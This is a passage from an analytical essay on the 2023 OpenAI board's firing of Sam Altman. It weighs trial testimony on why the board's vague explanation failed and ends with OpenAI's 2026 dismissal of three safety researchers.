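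Their best evidence was their six months of nearly daily contact with Altman, in which they wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Taylor praised his conduct again when he testified for the defence in 2026, according to Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI’s profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman*. Taylor's account deserves some weight, because he was doing the job Toner had done and could see whether Altman kept him informed. But for the first half of those six months, Altman knew that the two men were overseeing an inquiry into his conduct. Almost anyone would be forthcoming in that position, and his behaviour towards a new board is weak evidence of how he had treated the old one.

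Altman himself replied in an interview on 29 May 2024, the day after the podcast came out. He said, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." He was presumably denying that he had lied to the board, but he did not say which of her memories were wrong, and he accepted her basic facts when he explained the ChatGPT launch.

### What the 95% proves

Taylor's figure is accurate, since 747 employees, about 97% of the staff, signed the letter. But it is weak evidence against Toner's examples, because there is little reason to think fewer people would have signed if the examples were true. Most employees had never dealt with the board, and they complained in the letter that the directors had given them no written evidence. Few of them could therefore have judged whether Altman had misled anyone about the Startup Fund or McCauley's opinion.

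One of Toner's other explanations on the podcast was that people inside OpenAI heard they had only two options: either Altman returned at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. McCauley's testimony gives this some support. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

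Toner called this a false choice, and the final deal did keep D'Angelo on the board and include an investigation. But the company was in real danger. Murati, who knew Altman's faults, testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The staff's threat to leave was a large part of that risk, and Microsoft's job offers made the threat easier to carry out.

In Toner's account, money and loyalty also mattered to employees. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, in which investors would buy their shares. Others loved their teams or did not want to lose their jobs. These motives are understandable, and they do not depend on whether Altman had been honest with the board.

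Toner said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. This is the hardest of her explanations to check, because she named nobody. Hetzner describes agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's equity back and that he had not known about the provision. The agreements help explain why former employees kept quiet, but they don't show that current employees signed the letter out of fear.

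Taylor emphasised that senior leaders were among those who wanted Altman back. They included Sutskever and Murati, the two executives whose complaints had helped persuade the directors to fire him. Sutskever signed the letter, and Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to return. She said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Both evidently thought bringing him back was better than letting the company collapse, which is compatible with everything they had told the directors.

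Some of Altman's supporters also had reservations. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI during the crisis, told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Investors who had helped bring Altman back told Farrow they had given him the benefit of the doubt at the time.

The 95% figure is much better evidence that the directors had misjudged the company they oversaw. They had expected the firing to ease its management problems, but within three days nearly all its employees were threatening to leave.

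## Whether vagueness cost the board its case

Many people who followed the firing think the directors lost because they would not explain it. After reading Sutskever's testimony, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI* that the directors' refusal to explain, and especially Murati's refusal to back them up, had been "fatal". He thinks the firing would have worked, and Murati could have become chief executive, if the directors had been open about their reasons from the start and had otherwise handled things well.

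That lesson depends on four claims:

1. Staff and business partners needed grounds before they would accept the decision.
2. The board had specific grounds that it could have released.
3. Releasing them in time would have changed enough minds.
4. Releasing them would have done less harm than keeping quiet.

### Three silences

The directors hid their discussions from Altman before they fired him, told staff and executives little afterwards, and told the public even less. Their reasons for each were different, although people often treat all three as the same thing.

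The board's secrecy before the firing is the easiest part to defend, because Sutskever and Toner both expected Altman to undermine the discussions if he learned of them. But it left nobody outside the boardroom ready to defend the decision on Friday. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that the directors had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, and did not pull Altman's or Brockman's HR files.

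The directors no longer had this reason for secrecy after noon on Friday, when they told Altman he was fired but, by his account, refused to explain why. According to Field and Lopatto, he testified that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it", but they answered that it was too late to stop. He is not a neutral witness to that conversation, but chaos did follow.

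The directors may not have expected to need a fuller explanation. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had some reason to soften any criticism of it. However, he was criticising a process he had taken part in.

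### Whether staff and Microsoft needed reasons

The directors didn't legally need anyone's consent to fire Altman, but in practice OpenAI depended on researchers who could work elsewhere and on Microsoft, a partner that was ready to hire them all.

Many employees wanted reasons. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a news report from that week, describes widespread frustration about the lack of communication and some staff staying up all night to debate what to do. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* lists Murati and several other OpenAI leaders among the signers of the employee letter. These leaders would have had to run the company without Altman, and they could not easily defend the decision to their teams without an explanation they could repeat.

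Microsoft's position was different. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he became very concerned when the people leaving OpenAI began to talk about starting a new company. He wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft. He also had to reassure people who asked whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Listing the times Altman had misled his board would not have answered that question. Microsoft needed a credible plan for keeping the researchers together, and by Monday the only one included Altman.

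So the first claim is true of much of the staff but only partly true of OpenAI's most important partner.

### What the board could have released

McCauley confirmed in her deposition that the directors had examples. According to Heath, she added of Altman's alleged misreport about GPT-4 Turbo that "we saw screenshots to that effect". The directors also had Sutskever's memo.

Publishing the memo would have been reckless because it contained unchecked second-hand claims, and the screenshots would have pointed to Murati. But the directors could have used three sentences to describe three of the incidents from their own knowledge, without exposing a source or a secret technology: the launch of ChatGPT, the ownership of the Startup Fund and the remark attributed to McCauley.

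In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, Toner explained why she still did not share everything. As a former director, she still owed OpenAI confidentiality about the board's discussions, which former employees did not. She might have to testify, and lawyers could compare her statements and make trouble over small discrepancies. People had also told her things in confidence, and a full account would involve others who "don't need to be dragged in".

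These are good reasons for a former director to be careful in 2025, but they apply less well to the board in November 2023. A director's duty of confidentiality protects the company, and a board can normally decide to release its own company's information. The four directors were the entire board that weekend. Toner lost that power when she stepped down, so confidentiality explains her later silence much better than the board's.

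WilmerHale's investigation helps to explain why Toner said so little between December 2023, when the new board hired the firm, and March 2024. It doesn't excuse the old board's vagueness in the first five days after the firing, because the firm hadn't been hired yet.

Protecting confidants was a stronger reason to stay vague. If Altman came back, anyone who had complained about him would be working for him again, as Murati soon was. Yet the directors could have protected her and still described the three incidents they themselves knew about.

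The directors also had reason to worry about lawsuits. An accusation that someone lied on a particular occasion is easier to sue over than a general remark about candour, and proving even a true accusation in court can be slow and expensive. OpenAI's investors were already looking into legal action that weekend. Altman was worried too, and texted Murati that he was not sure what to do if the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits against me".

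The trial evidence does not establish that a lawyer told the board to say as little as possible. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short summary of The Verge's coverage, concludes from McCauley's and Toner's testimony that the board seemed to have had poor legal guidance, but adds that the evidence shown left unclear whether the directors had taken legal advice about the firing at all.

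### Murati's part

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed the document that removed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. Murati was the obvious person to explain the decision to staff because she led much of the company and had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. When the board defended itself in a memo on Sunday, Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on it, apparently referring to the memo.

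Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. In one she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She also hoped that Nadella could help undo the decision to appoint Shear. She was then the first to sign the letter in which employees complained that the board had never given them written evidence. That complaint may have been literally true, because the directors had explained their reasons to her in conversation. But she knew far more about those reasons than nearly everyone who signed after her.

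Toner also testified that Murati had told the directors she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was watching to see which way the wind would turn and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati did not see that legitimising the decision was partly her own job.

There is a good deal of truth in that line, but Toner has an interest in it, because blaming Murati for the collapse shifts blame away from the board. The directors chose Murati, and they seem to have announced her appointment without making sure that she would defend the reason for it. If they needed her to win others over, they should have settled that with her before Friday.

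A more sympathetic reading of Murati is also possible. In September 2022 she had written down her complaints about Altman, including "constant panic" over projects and goals, and had apparently given them to him directly. In her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related". She may have wanted Altman to stop undermining her without wanting him dismissed overnight, and the board was asking her to lead a company that she thought was about to fall apart.

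It is harder to sympathize with Murati's remark, in testimony reported by Field and Lopatto, that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam". The staff would have agreed, and they were right, but she could have told them part of what they were asking for and chose not to.

### Whether the reasons would have changed minds

Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence against the popular view that vagueness cost the board its case, because they knew the complaints and still wanted Altman back by the end of the weekend. Sutskever had written down most of the examples himself, so hearing more would have told him nothing new. He testified that he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, although Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his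 equity.

Some ordinary employees reasoned similarly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety and policy, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms.

However, the danger of collapse depended on what employees expected one another to do. A researcher has a much stronger reason to leave if she expects most of her colleagues to leave too. The directors therefore only needed to persuade enough of the 700 people, early enough, to keep the rest from expecting an exodus. Sutskever, who changed sides because he feared an exodus, might then have stayed on the directors' side.

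On this view, timing matters more than detail. The directors had from Friday afternoon until Monday morning, when the employee letter appeared, to make their case. If they had described three concrete incidents on Friday evening, with Murati beside them saying she recognised the problem, they might well have kept the support of much of the company. By Monday afternoon, the same facts would have reached people who had already signed the letter. Without Murati, the facts would have been less persuasive on any day, because staff would have been weighing the word of directors they hardly knew against that of a chief executive many of them admired.

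The examples could also have backfired. Some readers of the November statement assumed that Altman must have done something terrible, and an unannounced product launch and a badly disclosed venture fund seem minor by comparison. Toner told Labenz that she had no "hidden secrets" more shocking than what she had already said on The TED AI Show, only more detail. Some employees might have thought slightly better of Altman, as the LessWrong post's author did, and been angrier at the board for risking the company over so little.

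Toner's May 2024 interview looks like a test of whether vagueness cost the board its case, because the public finally heard specific reasons and Altman kept his job. Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, welcomed the news that Altman had given up the Startup Fund, but credited Dan Primack of Axios, who had raised the issue in February. Marcus also pointed to an article in The Information headlined "OpenAI CEO Cements Control as He Secures Apple Deal". Any practical effect of Toner's examples on Altman's position is hard to find.

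But it was a poor test. In November 2023 employees could still decide whether the board's choice would stand. Six months later they had nothing left to decide, because the board had been replaced, Altman was back, and removing him again would have meant a second crisis. Mowshowitz thinks it would now take behaviour ten times worse to put Altman in that much trouble again. Toner was also speaking as a former director with a reputation to defend, while in November she could have spoken for the board.

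Fortune (2024) covered Toner's examples alongside the departure of Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI and left complaining that the company had not given his team the resources it promised. He joined Anthropic on the day the podcast came out. Anyone who thought worse of OpenAI that week had several possible reasons, so we can't infer much from the interview about what effect the same facts would have had in the first two days after the firing.

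### What the silence cost

The lack of an explanation also made it easier for false ones to spread. Field writes that the November statement immediately set off a "laundry list of conspiracy theories". The best known concerned Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI research project on reasoning. Reuters reported that, before the firing, researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough, and many people concluded that the directors had seen something that frightened them.

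In 2025 Toner told Labenz that this was "totally false". She said the directors had known about the research but had never received such a letter and had not based their decision on one. She had not denied the story earlier because she did not want to get ahead of OpenAI's announcements about the work, which it later released as the reasoning models o1 and o3. Her confidentiality therefore left a false story about her own decision without a direct denial for more than a year. If the directors had given their actual reasons at the start, which they could have done without mentioning the research, people would have had much less need for Q* as an explanation.

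The Q* story cannot have caused the staff revolt, because Reuters published it only after the deal to bring Altman back. The theory that effective altruism was behind the firing circulated during the crisis. Mowshowitz calls it a "brilliant response" by Altman's side that buried the complaints about his conduct by blaming a movement. His claim that this was deliberate goes beyond the testimony, but the directors made the theory easier to believe by giving so little explanation of their own.

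Speaking up had risks too. The directors were discussing Altman's return with him within a day of firing him, and publicly accusing him of lying would have been awkward during those talks. A detailed accusation could have made a settlement harder and exposed the directors to a lawsuit. It might also have alarmed customers.

These risks look small compared with those the directors were already taking. That same weekend, they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Toner testified that this was "worth considering among our set of difficult options". She disputes Sutskever's account of the talks, but not that the board considered the idea. Handing the company to a competitor would have upset employees far more than hearing how the directors had learned about ChatGPT.

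On Friday, the directors should have told the staff about the three incidents and left out Murati's screenshots. That would have had little downside and improved their chances, even if they still lost. It probably would not have been enough without Murati's support, so failing to secure it in advance was at least as serious a mistake as the wording of the post.

### The dismissals of October 2026

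Almost three years later, with Altman in charge, OpenAI gave a similarly vague account of another dismissal. It fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company cited a "thorough investigation" and "clear policies on handling sensitive information" but did not publicly describe any violation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety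 team members*, reports more detailed accounts from two of the researchers. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside group auditing a security incident, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email using access that it had given her for recruiting and that she had already asked the IT department to remove. Balesni mainly described a motive, writing that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang's account is the most useful to an outsider because an IT request, unlike most motives, leaves a record. People who leave an AI company over safety can often be this specific about how it treated them without revealing anything about its models, though a former employee accused of mishandling information takes a risk by publishing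 the documents that might clear her.
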